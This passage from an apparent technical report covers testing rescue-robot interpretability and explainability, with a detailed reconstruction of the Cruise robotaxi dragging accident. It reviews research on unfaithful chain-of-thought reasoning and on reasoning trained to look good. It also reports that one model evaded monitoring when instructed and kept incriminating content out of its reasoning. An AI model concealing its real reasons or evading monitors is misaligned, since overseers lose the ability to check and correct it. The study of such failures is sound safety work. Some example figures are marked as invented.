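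Other studies found that displaying a system's uncertainty helped operators but increased their workload. When Helldin and others showed operators how accurate and how uncertain a system's sensor data were, the operators' trust improved and they classified targets better, but they decided more slowly. Kunze and others found that displays of uncertainty improved how people took over control from an automated system. The committee adds that too much information sometimes had a negative effect, depending partly on the operator's personality.

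Miller could accept nearly all of this evidence. Mercado's participants compared two plans at a computer, a situation very different from the overload he has in mind. Both that experiment and the one with the squad robot compared fuller displays with sparser ones, and neither tested a display against a briefing. They show that people with some attention to spare can use more information, but they can't show what happens to someone who has none, or whether an hour of training would have helped as much.

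The two positions conflict less once general rules are separated from the robot's current goal. A crew can learn in a classroom that the smoke robot turns back when smoke hides the far wall, as long as updates do not change that rule. But they cannot learn from a briefing that the robot is turning back now, and by the debriefing it has already come out. Miller's argument is therefore strong for reasons and general rules, which belong to levels 2 and 3, but weak for the current goal. If the operator really has no time to read a tablet, the designer can have the robot signal its goal with a tone, a spoken word or the way it drives.

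Training also affects how much people can infer from a live signal. The firefighter who had learned that the robot swings wide on purpose inferred more from the same curve, and an operator who knows the rule about smoke needs only to see "returning" to guess the reason. Endsley's concern about outdated mental models applies here. If an update changes the rule, the operator will infer the wrong reason from the same word and may be quite sure of it.

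A fire service could test this with its own robot by dividing operators into four groups. Two groups get a tablet that shows the robot's current goal, and the other two get one that shows only a map. Within each pair, one group gets an extra hour of training on why the robot changes its plans. All four groups take the freeze test twice, once with a quiet radio and once with a busy one. If the goal display helps only when the radio is quiet, Miller is right about this crew and this tablet. If the extra training improves operators' forecasts but they still can't name the current goal without the display, they need both the training and the display.

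## Testing interpretability: reading the reasoning of a learned system while it runs

In the freeze test, the tester compares the operator's answers with a log of the robot's goals. A robot that follows explicit rules can supply this log easily, because its software stores the current goal as a value. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The network may not contain any single value that corresponds to a goal. If the supplier fits such a robot with a light that means "returning to door", separate software has to estimate when to switch it on.

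The robot's movements may not reveal its reasoning either. A firefighter who infers the robot's goal from part of its path assumes that it takes efficient routes to goals she knows about, but a network that learned from examples may not. When the warehouse drone dived under a conveyor belt because of a reflection, it had no goal that a test could have listed as the correct answer.

Some robot models write text before they move, and engineers can also measure the activity inside the network, but both kinds of evidence can mislead. If the supplier uses the robot's written plan as the goal log, an operator who reads the plan off the tablet will score 100 per cent even if the robot's movements are unrelated to it. The tester therefore has to check the plan against the movements before using it to mark the operator's answers.

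### Robots that write a plan before they move

Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes in images and an instruction, writes a few lines of text, adds them to its input and then generates the movement. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (2025) gives the example of sorting laundry by colour. The model goes from the general rule (white clothes in the white bin, the rest in the black one) to a step, such as picking up the red sweater, and then to a small motion, such as moving the sweater closer.

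In another example, a humanoid robot called Apollo is packing a bag when a water bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left. The next line of text has the left hand pick up the bottle, so someone reading along would know which hand was about to move.

The developers claim that the text makes the robot significantly easier to interpret, but their support for this is "qualitative evidence", meaning examples like the bottle. Their failure figures also suggest a limit, because reading a sound plan does not warn an operator that the arm is about to fail to carry it out. In long tasks directed by a separate planning model, the failure rate was 22 per cent. Of those 22 percentage points, 9 came from wrong plans or instructions, 4 from ending a step too early or too late, and 9 from unsuccessful movements. *Do What You Say* (2025), a study of similar models, attributes most task failures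 to generated movements that do not carry out the plan.

Parada (2026) announced the latest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. One model keeps track of the workflow while another moves the arms and hands, according to *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a newer Apollo picked and packed car parts with a 96 per cent success rate. A robot could achieve that rate even if the text it wrote had little to do with its movements.

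### Changing the scene, then changing the plan

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. It compares two versions of a driving model, one with extra training to plan more accurate paths, on 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the paths even where the model's written reasoning had not changed or did not match the scene.

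A fire service can test whether the robot's written reasoning is faithful by changing the input that should decide its action. The tester takes a recorded scene of a smoke-filled corridor, makes a copy with the smoke removed from the camera images and range readings, and runs the network on both. With smoke, the robot should write that it is returning and turn back. Without smoke, it should write that it is continuing and drive on. The tester also makes a control copy with a change that should not matter, such as a different door colour, because a network that reacts to any edit would otherwise appear to be responding to the smoke. The results below are invented.

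| Text once the smoke is gone | Movement once the smoke is gone | Scenes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| "Continuing" | Drives on | 150 |
| "Continuing" | Turns back | 22 |
| "Returning" | Drives on | 18 |
| "Returning" | Turns back | 10 |

Neither the text nor the movement changed in ten scenes, so those scenes give no evidence about whether the two are connected. In the other 190, both changed together in 150 (79 per cent). The 22 scenes in which the robot turns back while its tablet shows "continuing" are the most dangerous, because a crew that relies on the tablet will be standing in the way.

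Even a perfect score would leave a doubt, since text and movement might each respond to the smoke separately. To find out whether the text steers the robot, the tester leaves the scene alone and overwrites the plan. Foutter and colleagues give the example of replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right", after which a faithful model has to turn right. In simplified notation, for the last piece of text before the movement:

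P(action | do(text = *t*), scene) = P(action | *t*)

The term "do" means that the tester sets the text instead of letting the model write it. The equation holds only if the scene affects the action solely through the text.

A fire service should not want the robot to follow its written plan in every case. If a tester overwrites the plan with "drive on", the robot should still stop at an open stairwell. The tester should therefore swap plans that are equally safe, such as searching the room on the left or the one on the right. She should also check what the tablet shows when something overrides the plan. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a mechanism that steers around hazards while the robot runs, and IT之家 reports that it increased safe task completion near people by 43 per cent. If such a mechanism changes the robot's movement after the plan is written, the operator needs to see that this has happened.

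*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a third method, on simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers cut the text short after each step, made the model act at once, and measured how far the action shifted. A large shift shows that the missing text affected the action, but not that the robot does what the text means. One variant saves time by producing text and movement out of step. It generally scored lower, probably because the text lagged behind the scene. A supplier who speeds up a robot in this way may make the text on its tablet less accurate.

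### When the scene is unfamiliar

Foutter and colleagues also trained a driving model to keep its text consistent with the scene and its planned path. A second model checked five links between the three and rewarded consistency. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61 per cent of responses, compared with 43 per cent for a model trained only on path accuracy, but the average path error was about 4 per cent larger. They acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text.

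They then used software to paint hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. Another AI model judged whether the text and the planned path were each a proper response to the hazard, and whether the two matched.

| Driving model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
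| Alpamayo-1.5-10B, an openly available model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained on path accuracy produced text that called for slowing down but planned a path that sped up. Foutter and colleagues point out that their model did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on the combined measure. But their model's 7.6 per cent is five scenes and Alpamayo's 4.6 per cent is three, so the improvement is a difference of two scenes. If the text and path of the consistency-trained model had responded independently of each other, they would still have coincided in about four scenes.

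The low absolute figures are more informative. None of the models had seen AI-edited images in training, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication rather than a measure of driving ability. The models only planned paths, which no car drove. But smoke, rubble and damaged walls will often be unfamiliar to a rescue robot too, so a fire service should not assume that a robot's text will match its movements in a real fire because it did in a training block.

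### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Researchers have studied written reasoning, called a chain of thought, more extensively in language models that answer questions or operate software. In one common test, researchers include a hint to the answer in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that models trained to reason at length often used such hints without mentioning them.

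How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If a robot test used only alarming changes, such as flames or falling beams, testers might similarly greatly overestimate how often the robot's reasoning mentions what influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions with no planted hints.

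A tester also needs to know how often the text should mention a cause. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that compares how often the text mentions a cause with how often that cause changed the behaviour. Suppose the smoke robot turns back in 80 of 100 runs with smoke and in 20 of 100 otherwise identical runs without it (invented figures). Smoke then accounts for at least 60 of the 80 returns, or 75 per cent. If the text mentions smoke in 45 of the 80, or 56 per cent, the score is 0.56/0.75, or 0.75. The score does not require a mention in all 80 because the robot would have made some of those returns anyway.

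*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why reading a model's written reasoning can still be useful. The first is that a model may be unable to solve a hard task without writing things down. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which passes data through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text. The second is that a model may tend to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks, though Korbak and colleagues consider this a weaker basis for monitoring.

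A robot's written reasoning is probably weaker evidence about its physical actions than about its long plans. Planning a search of a whole floor may take many steps, which the network may need to write down, but it could probably turn round in a corridor without writing anything relevant. The operator would then have the worst evidence about the sudden movements that could injure someone.

Korbak and colleagues warn that training can also make the text less informative. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, whatever determined the answer. They also have doubts about showing the text to users, since developers might then be pressured to make it look safe. Their concern applies to the consistency training by Foutter and colleagues, which rewards the text directly. That training did make the text and the path agree more closely, which is what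 an operator needs. But once a supplier has trained a robot to pass a consistency check, the fire service needs a different test, such as overwriting the plan, to show whether the text steers the movement.

Later measurements are mixed. Guan and others designed tests of whether a monitor, usually another model, can work out certain facts about a model's behaviour from its output. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports similar results for DiffusionGemma and the standard Gemma model, although DiffusionGemma produces less text. On some of the same tests, the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) matches GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size.

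OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of the decrease as "substantial". Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also found that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so a model's behaviour can improve while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

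*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely. This finding is compatible with the decline in Astra, because a model can follow every step it writes and still leave out something that mattered.

Design changes could make a system's written reasoning useless for interpreting it. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which send data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. In robotics, *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several projects from 2026 that replace some or all of a robot's written reasoning with internal numbers.

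The findings on hints, monitors and Astra all come from language models, and nobody has shown that the same rates hold for physical robots.

### Reading the network's internal activity

When a network processes an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers in model interpretability try to find out what these numbers represent. Their simplest tool is a linear probe, a small formula that estimates one fact from one layer's activations.

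Suppose the engineers want a warning that the smoke robot is about to turn back. They record one layer's activations at 2,000 moments and label each moment by whether the robot turned back within the next three seconds. A computer then finds one weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high before a turn and low otherwise. A standard formula converts the sum *s* into a probability:

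P(turn) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

A real layer has thousands of activations, but three are enough to show the calculation. If they are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, the weights are 0.5, 2 and 1, and the constant is −1.5, then *s* is 0.1 + 3 − 0.4 − 1.5, or 1.2, so the estimated probability of a turn is 77 per cent. Finally, the engineers test the probe on runs from buildings they did not use to fit it, because the probe may have learned to recognise the walls of the training block.

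A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of VLA models, probes could read the models' grounding, the link between an instruction and the things in view, with over 99 per cent accuracy. The fault under investigation lay later, in the part of the network that produces the action. A tablet displaying such a probe's output could correctly show that the robot had identified the door while the robot drove somewhere else.

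Engineers can test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations. They calculate a direction, *d*, by taking the average activations just before the robot turns back and subtracting the average activations at other moments. While the robot runs, they replace the activations *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the size of the change. If the network uses the information, a positive *α* should make the robot turn back more often and a negative *α* less often. They repeat the test with random directions of the same length, because any large change to the activations may disturb the robot.

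Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used interventions to change the behaviour of two VLA models without retraining them. They steered OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator and π0 on a UR5, a physical robot arm, so the technique works outside simulation. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats steering as a control problem, in which the system keeps adjusting the intervention according to its effect. In one example, an unsteered model moves the arm too low and fails to place a mug correctly.

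These demonstrations show that some internal directions affect movement, but not that a partner could read those directions in time to get out of the way, because nobody in them had to rely on a reading. A probe that people depend on needs its own accuracy figures, and sufficient accuracy is hard to achieve when the event is rare. Suppose the smoke robot turns back at 1 in 100 decisions, and the probe catches 95 per cent of the turns but also gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of the other decisions. In 1,000 decisions, it will give about 9 or 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones. About five in six alarms will be false, and a firefighter who moves aside for each one will soon stop responding to them.

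### What would count as passing

The smoke robot's contract allows the operator five seconds to state the goal after a change of plan. Suppose the network takes one second to write its plan, the radio link adds half a second, and the operator needs two seconds to look and read (these figures are invented). If the robot starts moving as soon as it has written the plan, it will travel 1.25 metres before the operator knows what it is doing. The designer could make the robot display its plan and wait before turning towards anyone.

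Where the model runs also matters. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that version 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay. In a burning building, the link may fail completely. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the previous generation included a smaller model that works without a network. It also reports that the planning model identified when an action should stop or was complete with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. The smoke robot travels about half a metre in that time.

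The operator must also be able to use the displayed text. Apollo's text includes lists of wrist rotations and small arm movements, which nobody could read while answering a radio. A fire service would need something closer to "returning to door", and the tester should check this short version against the robot's movements, since shortening can introduce errors. The tester can then run the freeze test with the text shown and with it hidden, scoring operators' answers against what the robot did next. In some runs, the tester should make the text wrong on purpose to find out whether operators notice the error from the robot's movement or believe the text.

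Finally, the signal has to pass in unfamiliar conditions, so the tester should repeat the tests in buildings and kinds of smoke that the supplier did not use, and score those runs separately. If the text matches the movement in 196 of 200 familiar scenes but only 150 of 200 unfamiliar ones, the combined score of 86.5 per cent does not show that the text is wrong in a quarter of the unfamiliar scenes, where the crew needs it most. The envelope can exclude unfamiliar conditions, but when the robot meets them, the crew will need another way to understand what it is doing or will have to keep out of its reach.

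An updated network may represent the same fact with different numbers, so engineers have to fit and test every probe again after each update. The fire service's right to hold back an update should also cover any that removes the written plan or moves part of the reasoning out of it. The robot might perform better after such an update, but its operator could no longer follow its reasoning.

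## Testing explainability after the event

The smoke robot's contract gives a reviewer who was not present one working day to find out why the robot took a particular action, using only the event record. Somebody must first preserve that record. The reviewer then reconstructs what the robot sensed and inferred, and proposes a cause. Engineers replay the event without that cause to see whether the action changes. Finally, a tester checks whether the people who need the explanation understand it.

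An accident in San Francisco shows what these steps involve. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car also hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

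Cruise commissioned two reports on the accident and filed them with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated why the car behaved as it did. Exponent could not guarantee that the data it relied on from Cruise were complete, and the public version of its report blacks out many technical details. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges the two reports' timelines and disagrees with some of their conclusions.

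### Preserving the record

The evidence was in several places and reached Cruise's staff at different times. The car sent a three-second video to a remote assistance centre within seconds of the impact. Most of its data stayed on board until the police let Cruise take the car back to its own premises, where staff began copying the data at 1.30 a.m. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, became available at 2.14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until 6.28 a.m., after it had processed everything else. Earlier, at 12.16 a.m., press officers who did not know about the dragging had drafted a note for reporters stating that the car stopped completely right after the impact.

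A fire service can avoid some of this confusion by deciding in advance who will remove the robot's memory before anyone restarts the robot, and who must be told as soon as a copy is ready. The person who removes the memory should also save the software version and any map the robot used. The Cruise car's map mislabelled the edge of its lane, and the mistake affected what the car did. If somebody had corrected the map without keeping the old one, a later replay might have produced a different action for no apparent reason.

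Investigators also need maintenance records. Technicians had recalibrated one of the car's front cameras on the morning of the accident, so Exponent had to consider whether a faulty camera caused it. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

The record also needs a common clock and enough readings per second. The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds between its first stop and its second movement. A log that recorded speed ten times a second would have had an even chance of missing the stop. A reviewer might then have concluded that the car never stopped. Koopman found that the published figures for when the Nissan came to rest differ by up to 0.6 seconds. This discrepancy matters little here, but a similar one between two of the autonomous car's logs could have made its decisions appear in the wrong order.

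### What the record has to hold

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, covering sensor data, actuator actions and control software decisions. By then the project behind the standard had built and tested recorders for robots including the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

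A cheap recorder is most likely to omit the software's decisions. When the Cruise car hit a pedestrian and drove on, its software had registered a collision but got its location wrong. With a record of only video and motor commands, a reviewer might well have concluded that the software had not detected the impact, a fault that calls for a different repair.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture designed to record this information. Its "central executive" combines a belief-desire-intention agent, which chooses plans according to its beliefs, with an "explainer", which stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent derived from them, and the plan each event triggered. All of the robot's information passes through the central executive. Other components may communicate directly to avoid bottlenecks, but only if the central executive receives the same information at the same time. Otherwise,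 a bumper switch wired straight to the motors, for example, could stop the robot with no record of why. Luckcuck and colleagues leave building the architecture to future work.

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) want a system to remember the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one, as well as the plan it chose. Suppose the smoke robot scores its options before acting, and the record shows 0.52 for turning back and 0.50 for waiting (invented figures). The scores are so close that a slight change in the smoke could have led the robot to wait instead. Without them, a reviewer might think the robot had a strong reason to turn back.

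A full record still has to be turned into an explanation. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) point out in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* that a useful explanation simplifies, whereas a complete one would just report everything the system did. The record should still hold more than any one reader needs, because nobody knows before an accident which details will matter. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues likewise see the black box's data as material for a wider investigation. Exponent also used the police report, design documents and interviews with Cruise's engineers.

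### Reconstructing what the system inferred

The reviewer puts what happened and what the software inferred side by side. For the Cruise car, the main events were as follows.

| Seconds from the car's first contact | In the street | In the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | It has tracked both but not considered that they might collide |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane | It tracks her only intermittently and does not brake |
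| −0.25 | The car is about to hit her | It detects occupied space ahead and orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | It registers a collision but places it at the side of the car |
| 1.78 | The car stops | It does not accept the spot as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car moves off and drags her | It carries out a pull-over |
| 5.8 | The car is still dragging her | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
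| 8.8 | The car stops for good | It has not classified or tracked her since the impact |

To locate the impact, the software used its tracking from just before it happened. The pedestrian was then so close that the car's lidar, a laser range sensor, detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracking therefore put her beside the car instead of in front of it.

Cruise's collision protocol required an emergency stop for a frontal collision of this kind, but a stop in the outermost lane for a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because the map mislabelled the lane's edge, the software did not identify the car's position as a suitable place to stop, and the car kept driving.

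No component had broken, so an investigator who looked only for faults would have found nothing to repair. Koopman calls such problems "functional insufficiencies", meaning that a system works as its engineers built it but cannot cope with the situation. Comparing the two columns shows where the software's representation of the street first went wrong, which is usually the best place to look for a cause.

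### Why this and not that

People who ask why a machine did something often want to know why it did that instead of something else. The alternative in such a contrastive question determines which causes are relevant.

Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that patrols a store of low-level nuclear waste. It drives between waypoints, takes radiation readings and keeps a set distance from the steel drums. As the rover travels from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, the agent controlling it interprets sensor data as an obstacle. Because the rover must not collide with obstacles, the agent diverts it to Waypoint C. Later the operator asks, "Why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?"

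The explainer works backwards through the stored trace to find the plan to go to C, the belief that triggered the change of plan and the sensor data behind that belief. It can then answer that the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover is not supposed to hit obstacles. It could add a picture so that the operator can check whether the obstacle was real, since the trace shows only what the agent believed. If the "obstacle" was a reflection on a wet floor, the answer would still correctly give the rover's reason, even though the belief behind it was false.

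The answer also covers only the alternative named in the question. An obstacle on the way to B explains why the rover did not go there, but not why it chose C over a Waypoint D that was also free of obstacles. To explain that choice, the explainer would need another entry in the trace, such as the order in which the agent tries its plans.

An inspector may also ask about something the rover has not done, such as "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" No trace exists, so the explainer creates one with a dry run. It tells the agent to go to X and lets it reason without moving. The agent finds that it cannot carry out the plan, and the explainer reports that, on the rover's map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Engineers would have to modify an ordinary agent to support dry runs, but they could then question it about every safety rule in a simulator before installing it in a robot.

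Unlike a model checker, a dry run tests only one instruction in one situation. It also relies on the same map as the rover. If the map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover may give the inspector a reassuring answer and then drive up to the real drum. Such tests should include wrong maps, as the Cruise car's mislabelled lane edge shows.

Rule-based agents can easily answer contrastive questions, such as why they did not go to B, because the alternative is already in the program. "Go to B" is a plan with written conditions, and the explainer only has to find the condition that failed. A neural network that turns images into movements has no written conditions to check, so engineers have to search for a change to the image that would have sent it to B. They may find many, including faint patterns in the pixels that nobody would accept as a reason. They therefore usually restrict the search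 to things a person can name, such as smoke, a box or a closed door, and may miss other causes.

The Cruise car combined learned and fixed components, and the investigation got further with some questions than with others.

- Why did the car pull over instead of staying where it was? The software had placed the collision at the side, and the protocol and the map did the rest.
- Why did it place the collision at the side instead of the front? The lidar saw little more than a leg, and the tracking was inconsistent.
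- The software did not anticipate that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian. Why not? A learned model predicted how each of them would move, and the public report establishes that the software ignored a possible collision between them, but gives no deeper reason.

Koopman has another alternative in mind and asks, in effect, why the car moved at once instead of waiting for a person to look. The answer is that Cruise had designed the car to move after some collisions without permission from its remote staff, which has nothing to do with the side of the impact. Exponent treated Cruise's overall safety systems and culture as outside its scope, so its explanation can be correct and still omit what Koopman considers one of the main lessons.

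### Removing the proposed cause

Engineers begin by replaying the event unchanged. If the software does not repeat the original action, they cannot draw conclusions from replays in which they change something. Software whose components run in parallel may give different results from the same data, because small differences in timing change the order of its calculations. Engineers must then run each version of the replay many times. Suppose the smoke robot turns back in 47 of 50 unchanged replays, in 4 of 50 with the smoke removed, and in 46 of 50 with a door recoloured as a control (invented figures). The smoke would have made the difference in most runs, although the robot sometimes turns back without it.

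The obvious test for the Cruise car is to replay the moment after the impact with the collision correctly placed at the front. The public version of Exponent's report does not describe such a replay, but its account of the protocol and the map implies what each combination should produce.

| Where the software places the collision | Lane edge on the map | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Mislabelled | Pull over, as it did |
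| Front | Mislabelled | Make an emergency stop |
| Side | Correct | Stay, because it is already in a suitable place |
| Front | Correct | Make an emergency stop |

If this account is complete, correcting either mistake would have kept the car still, but Exponent calls the false side impact the root cause and the map a contributing factor. A judgement about safety can justify that ranking, though a replay alone could not. With a correct map, the car would have stayed still only because it happened to be in the right lane. After a similar collision in another lane, it might still have driven off.

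A simple replay misleads when either of two factors was enough to cause the event. Suppose the smoke robot turns back whenever the smoke is dense or its casing is too hot, and both were true when it retreated. If engineers replay the event without the smoke, the robot still turns back because of the heat, and if they replay it without the heat, it turns back because of the smoke. Neither factor appears to matter until engineers remove both together and find that the two account for the retreat.

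A replay is also reliable only until the software chooses a different action from the one recorded. After that, the robot would have been somewhere else, and the recording no longer shows what its sensors would have detected. Engineers can use the Cruise recording to test whether the software would have ordered the car to move at 1.83 seconds. If it orders the car to stay, the later images from the dragging can't be used for the rest of the replay, and engineers need a simulator or a calculation to support any claim about the following seconds.

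Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the software would have had to order braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in the lane at about that moment, so a system that reacted only to her landing would have had to do so instantly. Koopman concludes from the same figure that the car had enough time. Exponent states in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, which left about 2.1 seconds to recognise the danger and order braking. An investigator should therefore state exactly which earlier fact a counterfactual changes, because "if the car had reacted" could refer to the first collision or to the pedestrian in its lane, and the answer depends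 on which is meant.

### What anyone could have known earlier

Before the accident, an engineer who knew the collision protocol could have forecast that the car would stop after a frontal impact. That forecast would have been wrong, because the car's behaviour depended on where the software judged the impact to be. According to Cruise, this was the first injury to a pedestrian involving one of its driverless cars in more than five million miles, so the company had almost no experience of what its cars did after hitting a pedestrian. Tests in which the car struck a dummy close to the bumper, where its sensors had a poor view, might have revealed the problem, but only if they continued after the first stop.

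During the accident, a bystander who saw the car stop had 0.05 seconds before it moved again. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. Even a perfect display would have shown them only that the software had registered a side impact and was moving the car to the edge of the road. Someone who had seen the pedestrian go under the car would have recognised the mistake, but could have acted on this only if the car had waited. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from the remote staff before moving again. That would have given them time to compare the software's conclusion with the video.

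At 3.45 a.m., about six hours after the accident, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. This did not explain why it had moved. By early November Cruise had traced the movement to the software that detects collisions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected units, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that the car tries to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Exponent's report followed on 12 December.

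This suggests that the fire service should set separate deadlines for two answers: what the smoke robot did, within about an hour, and why, by the end of the next working day. It doesn't show that one working day is too short for this robot, which is a simpler machine.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the action, and it can be plausible without being faithful if it merely fits what people already know and expect. In the Cruise case, the car pulled over after the collision because its software had the pedestrian's position wrong. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is that the software did not recognise her as a person. It did lose track of her and stop classifying her correctly, but after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian, so the missing label did not cause the pull-over.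 Engineers who accepted the plausible explanation might have spent months teaching the software to recognise people lying on the road, and the improved software could still have got the next pedestrian's position wrong.

Some definitions of an explanation do not require it to be correct. Leue and colleagues compare four that require only that the information help somebody understand the matter, and they argue that correctness should be part of the definition. A contract should also require explanations to be correct.

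Feature-attribution methods produce heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several of these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heat map should change completely. For some methods, such as guided backpropagation, it hardly changed. Their maps still outlined the objects in the picture, much as an edge detector would, and people could easily mistake these outlines for evidence of what the network had used. Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the test. An engineer who wants to use a heat map in an investigation should first run the same check on the robot's own network.

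Written explanations need a different check. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treats a model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. The software asks a model a question about a picture, identifies the things its explanation cites, and edits them out of the picture one by one. If the model cited a wet road but gives the same answer when the road is dry, the explanation fails the test. The test found substantial gaps between several models' explanations and what their answers depended on, using 120 questions.

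This method can detect when an explanation cites a cause that had no effect, but it may miss a real cause that the model left out. The older counterfactual test checks for such omissions, as the experiments with planted hints did. If a change to the input alters the answer, the explanation should mention it. A refined version also considers how much each change matters. Suppose removing the smoke lowers the probability that the robot turns back from 95 to 55 per cent, and removing a lamp lowers it from 95 to 94. Turning back remains the most likely action in both cases, so the older test would count neither change. Under the refined version, explanations should mention smoke much more often than lamps.

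*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both versions to eight openly available models that answer questions about pictures. When removing an object substantially changed the answer's probability, explanations written after the answer mentioned the object more consistently than reasoning written before the answer. Explanations written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, but an explanation can describe a process correctly without being part of it. Exponent's explanation was not part of the car's software either. The result does not show that the models have access to their own reasons, because a model that sees the picture and the answer can often guess which object mattered, as a person could.

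These studies concern answers about pictures rather than movements. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies on systems that explain themselves and found that most approaches were still at the concept stage. So there is little evidence on how often robots correctly explain their past movements, and a fire service would have to measure this itself.

Suppose the supplier adds a language model that reads the robot's log after a mission and writes a paragraph for the crew explaining why the robot turned back. The tester can edit copies of the log to find out whether the paragraph depends on it. In one set of copies, she replaces the entry "smoke hides far wall" with "casing too hot" and changes the sensor readings to match. The stated reason should change accordingly. In another set, she deletes every entry that bears on the reason. The model should then write that the log does not show why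 the robot turned back. If it still gives smoke as the reason, it is relying on what usually makes such robots turn back, and its explanations will be least reliable after unusual accidents. These edits test only whether the paragraph follows the log, so the replay is still needed to check whether the log gives the true cause.

### Checking that the reader has understood

Cruise had obtained the full video before it met the regulators on 3 October, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that staff meant to play the video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging, because they assumed the officials would ask about it. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Quinn Emanuel called the approach fundamentally flawed, though it did not interview the officials. Whatever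 Cruise's motives, nobody checked what the officials had understood. It would have been enough to ask them whether the car moved after it first stopped and where the pedestrian was at the time.

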